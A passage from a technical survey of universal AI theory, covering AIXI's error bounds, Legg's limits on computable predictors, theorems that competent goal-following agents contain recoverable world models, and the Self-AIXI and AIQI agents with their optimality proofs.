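For a deterministic sequence, E_μ is zero and the right-hand side is about 1.39 K(z). If K(z) is 20 bits, the pure predictor makes at most about 28 errors, while the agent's bound is about a million times an unknown constant. The pure predictor's bound is also useful for noisy sources. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe and the informed predictor makes a million errors, the pure predictor makes at most about 54,000 more.

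The proof of the agent's error bound tracks the probability that the mixture ξ assigns to all the rewards so far, given the guesses. This probability starts at 1. One of the programs in ξ stores the sequence and rewards correct guesses, so it always contributes at least α = 2^(−K(z)−O(1)) to the probability that the right guess earns a reward. The agent chooses the guess with the higher probability of reward under ξ. If that guess is wrong, ξ must still have assigned a probability of at least α to its being rewarded, and the reward of 0 removes that probability from the total. The total can't fall below 0, so the agent can make at most 1/α errors.

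The pure predictor does better because each of its errors at least halves the remaining probability, as in Leike's argument for deterministic sources. That requires the probabilities of a next bit of 0 and a next bit of 1 to share a single total, but the probabilities that AIXI's two guesses are right don't. For each guess, the chances of reward and no reward add up to at most one, but the chance that 0 is right doesn't limit the chance that 1 is right. AIXI has not been told that it is in a prediction game, and its class includes environments in which both guesses fail. If AIXI gave a guess of 0 a 2 per cent chance of success and a guess of 1 a 1 per cent chance, it would guess 0, and a failure would remove only 2 per cent of the remaining probability.

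If errors are that numerous, nearly all of them must be of this kind. When the agent gives its guess at least an even chance and fails, the probability of the history falls by at least half, which can happen only about K(z) times. In all its other errors, the agent correctly expects to fail and is wrong only about the guess it did not make. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI inherits the guarantees of Solomonoff's method, including the smallest number of prediction mistakes. That is true of its forecasts of percepts, but by that measure a wrong guess is not a mistake if the agent correctly forecast that it would fail.

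Hutter suspected that the agent's true number of errors is proportional to K(z). His arguments, which he admitted were weak, were that the two guessing rules look alike and that he could not construct a sequence on which the agent does worse. He also conceded that AIXI would not be good enough for realistic applications if the exponential bound were sharp.

In other environments, the number of errors can't be kept from growing exponentially with complexity. Suppose that one of N actions always earns a reward and the rest never do. Describing the right action takes about K = log₂ N bits, but any policy may have to try the other N − 1 first, making roughly 2^K errors. With a million actions, the description is only about 20 bits long, but each failed attempt rules out just one action. Predicting a bit is easier because a wrong guess reveals the right answer. So no useful bound for agents in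 general can depend on the complexity of the environment alone.

Hutter suggested that a bound like 2^K could become useful after a while, because the history may by then contain most of the information about the environment. The complexity that remains, given the history, would then be small, and so would 2 to that power. However, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) reports that the weights environments have after a history do not generally match their remaining complexity in the way this argument requires. It also lists as open whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's method. The difficulty disappears if the class contains only passive environments, which the agent's actions cannot influence, because AIXI then reduces to Solomonoff's predictor.

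An agent that looks further ahead can predict badly under some priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent strongly believes that departing from a chosen policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy always guesses 0, the agent could keep guessing 0 through the sequence 010101… and be right only half the time.

### What computable predictors cannot do

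M and AIXI are both incomputable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how much of their generality a computable method could keep. Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits and always halts with a guess at the next bit. It learns to predict a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg puts no limit on its time, memory or data.

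Every computable sequence has a predictor barely longer than the shortest program for the sequence, because the predictor can store that program and run it. Simple predictors can also learn very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complex the beginning.

No computable predictor p learns every computable sequence, because p gets every bit wrong on the sequence that flips each of its guesses. Leike repeats a version of this construction. Legg adds a bound on the sequence's complexity. A program for the sequence needs only p and a few instructions to flip p's output, so the complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant. Random guessing does not help, since a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities by simulating it.

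The main theorem is that a predictor that learns all sequences up to a high complexity must itself be complex. Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Since p fails on its own flipped sequence, that sequence must have a complexity above n, and so K(p) > n − c.

Legg shows that this limit is almost exact. A predictor can store h, the number of programs of length n or less that generate infinite sequences. At each step, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have produced enough bits, then predicts the next bit using one that agrees with the data. Storing h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, so for n = 1,000 the shortest adequate predictor is between 1,000 and 1,021 bits long, ignoring constants.

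There are even single sequences of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n can learn. Legg constructs one by taking the opposite of each guess made by a program that always follows whichever short predictor has made the fewest errors so far. Every short predictor then keeps making errors forever.

Legg proves that the sequences that are hard to predict take extremely long to compute. If, from some point on, a program always produces the nth bit of a sequence within 2ⁿ steps, then one fixed, short predictor learns that sequence by running all programs of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. For the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰. It is hard to see how any physical process could generate a sequence beyond this limit, so the obstacle to predicting realistic sequences is computation time rather than complexity. A predictor with limited time for each guess fails on the sequence made by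 running it and flipping each guess, which takes only slightly longer per bit than the predictor itself.

Legg's last theorem shows that any consistent formal system that can express the claim "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" has a threshold for n beyond which it cannot prove the claim for any p, even where the claim is true. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then output that p. The search program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n, so p would have a complexity of roughly log n. But by the main theorem p must have a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction once n is large. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. Adequate predictors exist above it, and Legg's construction produces them given a suitable value of h, but nobody can prove which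 value is suitable.

### From predictors to computable agents

Legg extends these results to reinforcement learners because an agent must predict which actions will bring reward. The reduction gives the same conclusion without assuming anything about how the agent works. For any computable deterministic policy, a short program can play the guessing game with it, supply the rewards that a given string implies, and output the policy's next guess. This program is a predictor in Legg's sense, and it is at most a constant longer than the policy. A policy that eventually guesses correctly on every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n − c, where c is a constant. This bound applies both to Q-learning agents and to agents that plan with an explicit model.

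The flipped-sequence argument also applies to policies. For every computable policy of this kind, there is a computable environment, about as complex as the policy, in which it never earns any reward. A policy that stored the sequence would earn the maximum reward at every step. AIXI is exempt only because it is incomputable, and the result still applies to any program that approximates it.

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, uses these limits to ask why practical methods based on universal theories had been "a mere shadow" of the originals. Researchers might not yet have found the right way to turn the theories into practical methods, or the obstacle might be fundamental. The theorems support the second explanation only for agents meant to master every computable environment up to a high complexity. A designer who settles for a narrower class, such as sequences that take little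 computation to generate, faces the problem of computing time instead. The limit on proof also applies to agents, because a proof that a particular agent masters every guessing game up to complexity n would give a proof about the corresponding predictor. Legg concludes that beyond some level of generality, prediction algorithms must be developed mainly by experiment.

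## Goal-following agents: recovering a world model from behaviour

In a prediction game the agent's action is a forecast, but in most tasks the agent acts without stating what it expects, so an observer has to infer what it has learned from its choices. An early and influential attempt to prove that successful action requires a model came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

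### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator that responds to events in a system, as an airport's control tower might respond to the aircraft around it. An event and a response together determine an outcome, and regulation succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Entropy measures how much the outcomes vary and is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum gives each event one fixed response, so its responses are a function h of the events.

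The proof considers an optimal regulator that sometimes gives different responses to the same event. If two of these responses led to different outcomes, using one more often and the other less often would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy. An optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy, so all its responses to a given event must produce the same outcome. Keeping only one response per event therefore leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the response a function of the event.

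Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. They conclude that designers of regulators have to build models, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Their title claims more than they prove. They note that some optimal regulators are not models, although they consider those regulators needlessly complex. Their function from events to responses is also just what reinforcement learning calls a deterministic policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that this function could even be constant. A shutter that stays closed keeps a darkroom dark in any weather, so it is a perfect regulator, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The function h also assigns no probabilities to future events.

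*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) rescues the slogan by changing what "model" means. It studies deterministic agents and environments, and calls an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and its environment together stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can collect pairs of agent and environment states from which this happens. When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently over time, like those of a careful reasoner who may sometimes forget things.

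Virgo and colleagues' result covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer attributes a single unchanging belief to it. They accept this as a trivial model and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. On their account, the model is as much a part of the observer's interpretation as of the agent.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had used the same point about observers to argue against internal models. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes mobile robots, called Creatures, that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each consists of several control systems that run in parallel, connect perception directly to action, and exchange little with one another. Brooks writes that a Creature has no central representation and that only an observer attributes one to it (quoted in the blog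 post *Brooks and a robot having a hug*, 2013). As Richens and colleagues summarise his position, the world is its own best model. A robot that can see the door, for instance, does not need to store where the door is.

The robots are good evidence that an agent can perform a fixed range of tasks without a central model. It is less clear how far the approach extends to an agent that must pursue new goals, the case Richens and colleagues address.

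### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues assume far more about the agent's abilities than Conant and Ashby did. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes and does not depend on the earlier history. The agent can reach every state from every other by some sequence of actions, so there are no traps. AIXI's class of environments is much larger.

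The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. The simplest goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal lists several of these sub-goals in order, and a goal may also contain alternative lists, only one of which has to be completed. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to succeed.

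The agent's policy gives one action for every combination of history and goal. It need not be optimal. The condition is that, for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible policy achieves ψ)

The failure rate δ is a form of regret measured relative to the best policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6.

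The theorem states that, if n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Together, these estimates form a world model. The observer needs to know how the agent would act when given certain goals, but not how it works inside or how it learned. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a policy and a model to find the goal. Their theorem uses a policy and its goals to find the model.

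### Finding the switch

Suppose that the observer wants to estimate p, the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Take action a now. Then go to s and try a there, m times in all, with at most k of the tries leading to s′.
- Take a different action b now. Then go to s and try a there, m times in all, with more than k of the tries leading to s′.

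The first action commits the agent to one alternative, so it shows the observer which one the agent has chosen. The goal has no deadline, and the agent can always return to s eventually, so the rest of the environment doesn't affect the best possible chance of success. That chance equals the probability of getting at most k heads, or more than k, in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

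The observer repeats the question with larger values of k. As k grows, "more than k" becomes less likely and "at most k" more likely, so at some point the agent switches from the first to the second. The table gives the chances for 20 tries and p = 0.3.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | more than k |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | more than k |
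| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | at most k |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | at most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 6, and dividing by the number of tries gives the estimate 6/20 = 0.3. In other cases, the estimate of p from 20 tries can be off by up to 0.05, because the agent switches at the median number of successes, which can differ from the mean, mp, by up to one.

A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 5 and k = 6, but not at k = 4 or k = 7. The agent must therefore switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate lies between 0.25 and 0.35. With δ = 0.9, the agent can switch anywhere from 3 to 9, but the observer still learns that p is between roughly 0.1 and 0.5.

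The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state. The method resembles offering someone bets at different odds to find out what probability they assign to an event. The proof uses only this family of goals, so the agent does not have to be competent at every goal of depth n.

### The bound in numbers

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for reaching s and taking the action and one for the result. The initial choice adds one more, so a goal with m tries has a depth of 2m + 1, and a depth of 101 means 50 tries. For p = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 if δ = 0 and at most 0.10 if δ = 0.5.

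The first of these figures is conservative, because 50 tries with an optimal agent are enough to find p to within 0.02. The general bound has to hold for every δ below 1, but for any such δ it still shrinks to zero as the depth grows. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 2,001, we can recover a probability of one half from its behaviour to within 0.05.

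The bound is less informative for rare transitions. For p = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, it is 0.014, which is larger than p itself. The chance of no success in 50 tries is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so an optimal agent chooses "at most k" for every k, starting with zero. It would make the same choices if s′ were impossible. An agent can therefore satisfy the condition without having learned that a rare transition can happen. Richens and colleagues say this matches the intuition that agents with limited horizons or some tolerance for failure need to know only the more common transitions. The missing knowledge would matter if the rare transition were a serious accident.

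### Agents with only one-step goals

For n = 1 the theorem gives no useful bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. They consider a myopic agent, whose goals are all to reach some set of states at the next step. To be optimal, the agent has to know which action is most likely to reach each set, but it doesn't need to know the probability of reaching it.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for one-step goals, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees an optimal myopic policy can never rule out such an environment, so any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1. At most, the policy ranks the actions by how likely they are to reach a set of states, which does not limit any single probability.

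A goal with three sub-goals is enough to show whether p, the probability that taking a in s leads to s′, is above one half. The agent can choose between "take a now, then go to s and try a, and reach s′" and "take b now, then go to s and try a, and fail to reach s′", and an optimal agent picks the more likely one. It is comparing a result with its opposite, whereas a myopic agent can only compare actions with one another.

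### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For each of 11 training lengths, they trained 10 agents, each on a different exploration, and averaged the results. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of these lengths.

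| Maximum depth of the test goals | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the observer recovered a better model from them. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth n at which an agent fell short of the best policy by no more than 4 per cent on average. The recovered model's mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem's bound. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about the model's accuracy. The procedure seems to need only good average performance, at least in a small environment.

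The experiment tested only agents that learned an explicit model from exploration and used it to plan, which limits what it shows about agents in general. It shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from the policy alone, but it does not test whether a model-free agent would contain one. The table is consistent with the procedure recovering an existing model, because raising the depth from 100 to 600 hardly reduces the error. The remaining error is probably the agent's own, which greater depth cannot remove.

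### Changed environments and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved a related result about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it, an agent with low regret across a family of interventions on the process that generates its data must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequential decisions.

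A causal model contains more information than transition probabilities do. Suppose each state records a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading. The transition probabilities give the chance of every combination of the two at the next step, but they do not show whether the room warms the thermometer or the reverse. An agent can pursue goals in an undisturbed room without knowing this, but it needs to know once somebody holds the thermometer in a warm hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

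### Random policies and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

For random policies, the observer looks for the k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most k" than "more than k". This works only if δ is below one half. The best chances of success for the two alternatives add up to one, so an agent that flips a fair coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half of what the best policy achieves. An agent with δ = 0.5 could therefore answer every question by flipping a coin and reveal nothing. When δ is below one half, Cifuentes's bound still shrinks like 1/√n, but it is looser than for an agent that does not randomise. For p = 0.5 and 50 tries, it is 0.11 for δ = 0 and 0.18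 for δ = 0.4, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 without randomisation.

The same bound holds if the agent cannot see the true state, even if all states look alike to it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the test goals have no deadline, so the agent can choose an alternative and then move about at random. Eventually it will have tried a in s as often as the goal requires, perhaps without noticing. Only the initial choice requires knowledge, and the agent must know p to make it.

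The result depends on the goals referring to true states, which the agent may be unable to recognise. If the goals referred only to observations, and all states looked alike, every policy would do equally well and the observer could recover nothing. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

Cifuentes also simplifies the test. Fully specifying a choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in 20 tries means listing all 2²⁰ sequences of success and failure, over a million. Each of Cifuentes's goals involves just two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. With p = 0.3, an optimal agent would rather attempt three failures in a row (probability 0.34) than a single success (0.3), but would rather attempt a single success than four failures in a row (0.24). From these two choices, the observer can conclude that p lies between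 0.276 and 0.318. For a deterministic agent with δ below one half, the error of this method shrinks like (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, study partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are environments whose true state the agent cannot see. They assume that the agent is optimal for a rich class of goals and that the environment restarts from time to time. The restarts let the observer recreate a history and test the agent on it repeatedly. From these tests, the observer recovers a model of future observations, but not of the hidden states. Recreating a history approximately instead of exactly adds a small, bounded error but greatly reduces the testing needed.

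A model of future observations is closer to AIXI's predictor. But AIXI has a single history and no restarts, so this result does not directly apply.

### Competence in pieces

All these results require the agent to do well on a family of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uniform competence over all goals is impossible in complex environments. They consider any agent that is less than optimal on some goal and ask it to achieve that goal repeatedly, returning to the start each time. If the agent achieves 99 per cent of the best possible success rate on one attempt, it achieves at most 0.99⁶⁹, or just under half, of the best possible rate for 69 successes in a row. With enough repetitions, it falls below any fixed fraction of the best possible rate above zero.

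The argument does not fully support that conclusion. It does not apply to an optimal agent. It also requires goals of unlimited depth, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues fixes a depth first. Finally, it covers only deterministic policies whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal. An agent with such a policy cannot remember which sub-goals it has completed, although errors would probably compound for many agents with memory too.

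The argument does weaken the guarantee that the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the depth grows, because that guarantee requires a fixed δ. If an agent instead loses 1 per cent of the attainable success with every additional sub-goal, the bound for p = 0.5 is tightest at a depth of about 100, where it is 0.12. By a depth of 500 it has risen to 0.39, because the agent's answers about such long goals are no longer reliable.

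Lu and colleagues therefore test competence one transition at a time. The agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in m tries, and the observer again looks for the switch. If the agent meets the standard on these goals, with δ below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For p = 0.5, 50 tries and δ = 0.01, the new bound is 0.013 and the earlier one is 0.07. This advantage disappears for less capable agents, because the second term does not shrink as the number of tries grows. At δ = 0.2, the new bound is 0.10 and the earlier one is 0.08.

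To certify a transition, the observer must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method therefore checks whether an agent has learned something the observer knows, but it cannot reveal facts about an unknown environment. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed the test. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on its way to write on the paper. As in the earlier experiment, these agents planned with an explicit model.

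### From "recoverable" to "used"

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They note that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan.

In the example with 20 tries, an agent could store 21 answers, with "more than k" for every k from 0 to 5 and "at most k" for every k from 6 to 20. The observer would recover the probability 0.3 from the position of the switch, at k = 6. But no part of this agent computes 0.3 or any other probability.

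Putting the switch in the right place required evidence about p. A model-free learner could have tried both alternatives many times for each k and kept the one that succeeded more often. The theorem implies that such a learner cannot become this competent without acquiring enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Model-free methods therefore lose one of their attractions, the hope of avoiding the difficulty of learning how the world works. The theorem does not show how the agent stores or uses the information.

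The number of possible goals gives some reason to expect an agent to have more than a table of answers. By Cifuentes's count, that number grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real agent could store an answer for every goal. The environment in the 2025 experiment has only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and an agent that knows them can plan for any goal. A model would therefore be very useful to an agent with limited memory and very many goals. But this argument assumes limited memory, which the theorem does not, and a table could easily hold the answers to the theorem's test goals.

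The recovery also assumes that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent falls short of the required standard on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would meet it. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection to representation theorems such as Leonard Savage's, which derive an agent's beliefs and preferences from its choices. An observer may be able to attribute beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, which requires no knowledge of the world. The observer therefore needs independent evidence that the agent is competent. If that evidence comes from watching the agent attempt the test goals, the observer could estimate p more simply by counting how often a leads from s to s′.

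Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that assumes the agent is competent by the standard of its own beliefs. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, whether they are true or false. But this variant already assumes the agent has a world model, so it cannot show that competent agents need one.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. In neural networks, they search the internal activity for representations of the world, alter them, and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this test may be circular, because an agent that responds competently to such changes must already have a causal model. The test still provides evidence about what drives the agent's choices, which the policy alone cannot provide.

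Two papers from 2026 extend the theory from policies to memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that receives no description of its situation and sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* reduces prediction to a series of bets with two options. An agent that acts on its memory must bet the same way after any two histories that leave its memory in the same state. If the histories call for clearly different bets, the agent will do badly after one of them. To achieve low average regret on such bets, the agent must therefore be in different memory states after these histories.

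This result concerns the agent's internals, but it doesn't show that the agent computes forecasts, because a memory that just stores the whole history also distinguishes all histories. AIQI, an optimal agent that predicts its returns instead of its percepts, seems to be a counterexample to the claim that every optimal agent must forecast its percepts.

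## AIQI: an optimal agent that predicts its returns and not the world

AIXI forecasts its percepts and then plans by working through every course of action. Self-AIXI (2023) avoids this planning by predicting its own later actions, but it still forecasts percepts. AIQI (2026) also avoids the planning, and it predicts its return directly instead of forecasting percepts.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

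Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, wanted a theory for programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs search through possible moves and also train a network to predict the moves that the search selects, so that later searches need less computation. Self-AIXI is an extreme case in which prediction replaces the search.

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture environment ξ and adds a mixture policy ζ, a weighted average of the policies it might turn out to follow. It updates the weights in ζ on its own actions, just as it updates the weights in ξ on percepts. To compare actions, it uses the action-value Q(π, ν, h, a), the expected return in environment ν from taking action a after history h and following policy π from then on. Its choice is

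aₜ = arg max_a Q(ζ, ξ, h, a)

This formula maximizes only over the current action and averages over the later actions that ζ predicts, whereas AIXI's formula also maximizes at every future step.

The choice can therefore depend on how well the agent expects to choose later. In the example with two levers and four pulls left, AIXI tries the uncertain lever R, which it values at 2.53, because it will use the better lever afterwards. Suppose that Self-AIXI instead expects to pull levers at random afterwards. It then values R at 1.73 and L at 2.00, so it pulls L. Yet if it had tried R, it would have used the better lever from then on, because it would have known that L pays 0.6 and whether R pays 0 or 1.

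Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value in ξ converges in expectation to AIXI's if the agent is "sensible off-policy". This means that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible value is at most slightly larger after the worst possible next action than after the action it actually takes. The ratio of the two shortfalls must stay below 1/γ, which is about 1.11 for γ = 0.9. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases.

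Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In one example, an agent on an island wants to reach another island and can swim well, but would rather stay put than drown. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in the water, it may never jump in, and so never find out that it would have swum. The condition excludes this case by assuming that the agent already acts almost as well in situations it avoids as in those it enters. Wyeth also tried to prove convergence from a clearer assumption, that the agent is nearly certain of its own policy, but now marks that proof as broken.

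Another gap in the 2023 proof is that it requires the class of policies in ζ to include Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues leave the search for an interesting class that meets this requirement to future work.

They also compared approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI on five small tasks, with one run of 10,000 steps for each. The Self-AIXI version received more reward in three tasks and about the same in the other two. In a 4×4 grid, for example, it received 0.24 per step, compared with 0.0 for the AIXI version. This is weak evidence, and both versions still searched ahead. The self-model only replaced random moves in the simulated futures.

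### How AIQI chooses an action

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee remove the environment mixture as well. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), applies Bayesian prediction to its own returns. The Q is the usual symbol for action-values.

An infinite sum of rewards never becomes fully known, so AIQI predicts the discounted sum of the next H rewards. It multiplies this sum by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and rounds it down to a multiple of 1/M. For example, with γ = 0.9 and H = 3, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.1 × (1 + 0.81) = 0.181. If M = 100, AIQI records 0.18. Rounding leaves only M possible returns, so a sequence predictor can treat them as symbols.

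When H = 3, the return from step 5 depends on the rewards at steps 5, 6 and 7, so the agent doesn't know it when it chooses its actions at steps 6 and 7. If AIQI wrote a return into its history at every step, the most recent entries would always be missing. It therefore inserts returns only every N steps, counting back from the current step, where N is at least H. The table shows which returns it uses when H = 3 and N = 4.

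| Step at which AIQI chooses | Steps whose returns it inserts | Last reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 5 | step 7 |
| 10 | 2, 6 | step 8 |
| 11 | 3, 7 | step 9 |
| 12 | 4, 8 | step 10 |
| 13 | 1, 5, 9 | step 11 |

Steps 9 and 13 belong to the same series, and there are N such series in all. AIQI keeps a separate predictor for each.

Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture ψ whose hypotheses are return-predictors. A return-predictor takes the history, the inserted returns and the proposed action, and gives a probability for each of the M possible returns. When a return becomes known, AIQI updates the weights of its hypotheses in the same way that AIXI updates the weights of environments, but with returns in place of percepts. The hypotheses can use past observations as evidence, but they do not predict future observations.

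AIQI then estimates the value of each action by its expected return:

Q̂(h, a) = Σ z · ψ(z | h a), over all M possible returns z

With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. The method is a form of Monte Carlo control, the simplest kind of model-free learning. In Monte Carlo control, an agent estimates action-values from the returns it has collected.

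The return depends on what the agent does during the next H steps, so AIQI also predicts the consequences of its own future choices. When its choices improve, its returns change, and the predictors have to learn the new returns.

### The optimality theorem

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. With probability one, the difference between the best possible value and AIQI's value eventually falls to ε or less and stays there, or at worst exceeds ε by an amount that shrinks to zero. This holds in every environment for which AIQI's predictors have a grain of truth, which here means that the true return-predictor is one of their hypotheses. The theorem sets these requirements:

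- exploration rate τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10
- number of return levels M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ))
- horizon H long enough that the rewards beyond it carry at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the total weight
- period N ≥ H + log_γ(ε/5)

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the product ε(1 − γ) is 0.01, which gives the values in the middle column.

| Requirement for ε = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate, at most | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
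| Return levels, at least | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Horizon | 66 | 917 |
| Period, at least | 104 | 1,307 |

With a period of 104, AIQI runs 104 separate predictors, and each receives one return every 104 steps. After a million steps, each has received about 9,600 returns.

The result is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. That theorem concerns deterministic policies, such as AIXI's, and rules out a guarantee that they come within any tolerance below 1/4 of the optimum in all those environments. AIQI acts at random some of the time and only has to come within ε of the optimum.

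The theorem also does not guarantee that AIQI will collect much reward. It compares AIQI's value with the best value still attainable from its current history, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can count as optimal. Suppose one of two actions always leads to a trap with no further reward, and random exploration takes this action with probability 0.0005 per step. The risk lowers AIQI's value by less than 0.005, well within the tolerance, but the agent has a 99 per cent chance of falling into the trap within 10,000 steps. After that, no action can earn any reward, so the agent's shortfall from the best attainable value is zero.

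The theorem extends to other discounting schemes if the weights fall at least as fast as a geometric sequence. This excludes the weights 1/t² that Hutter finds appealing for AIXI, because with these weights the planning distance grows without limit, so no fixed H is long enough.

### The proof in three steps

The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions converge. The true return-predictor has a positive weight in the mixture, so the mixture dominates it, just as M dominates every computable source. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true ones along the history that occurs.

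That alone would imply little about actions AIQI rarely takes. But random exploration gives every action a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions, so every short sequence of actions has some minimum probability. If AIQI's forecasts were badly wrong after one of these sequences, its overall forecast error would noticeably increase. The errors must therefore become small after every short sequence, including those AIQI would follow only through random exploration.

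The period N is longer than H so that this argument works. With N = 104 and H = 66, the proof covers decisions up to 38 steps ahead. The most recent return that such a decision relies on comes from 104 steps before it, so AIQI already knows that return now.

The next step bounds the one-step gap, which is the difference between the value of the best current action and the value of AIQI's policy, if AIQI follows its usual policy afterwards. AIQI picks the action with the highest estimate, so it can choose wrongly only if its estimates are wrong. Once the forecasts have converged, each estimate is off by at most 0.001 from rounding and 0.001 from ignoring rewards beyond the horizon. The errors in the estimates for the chosen action and the best action can add up to 0.004. The proof allows another 0.002 for random actions, so the expected one-step gap is at most 0.006.

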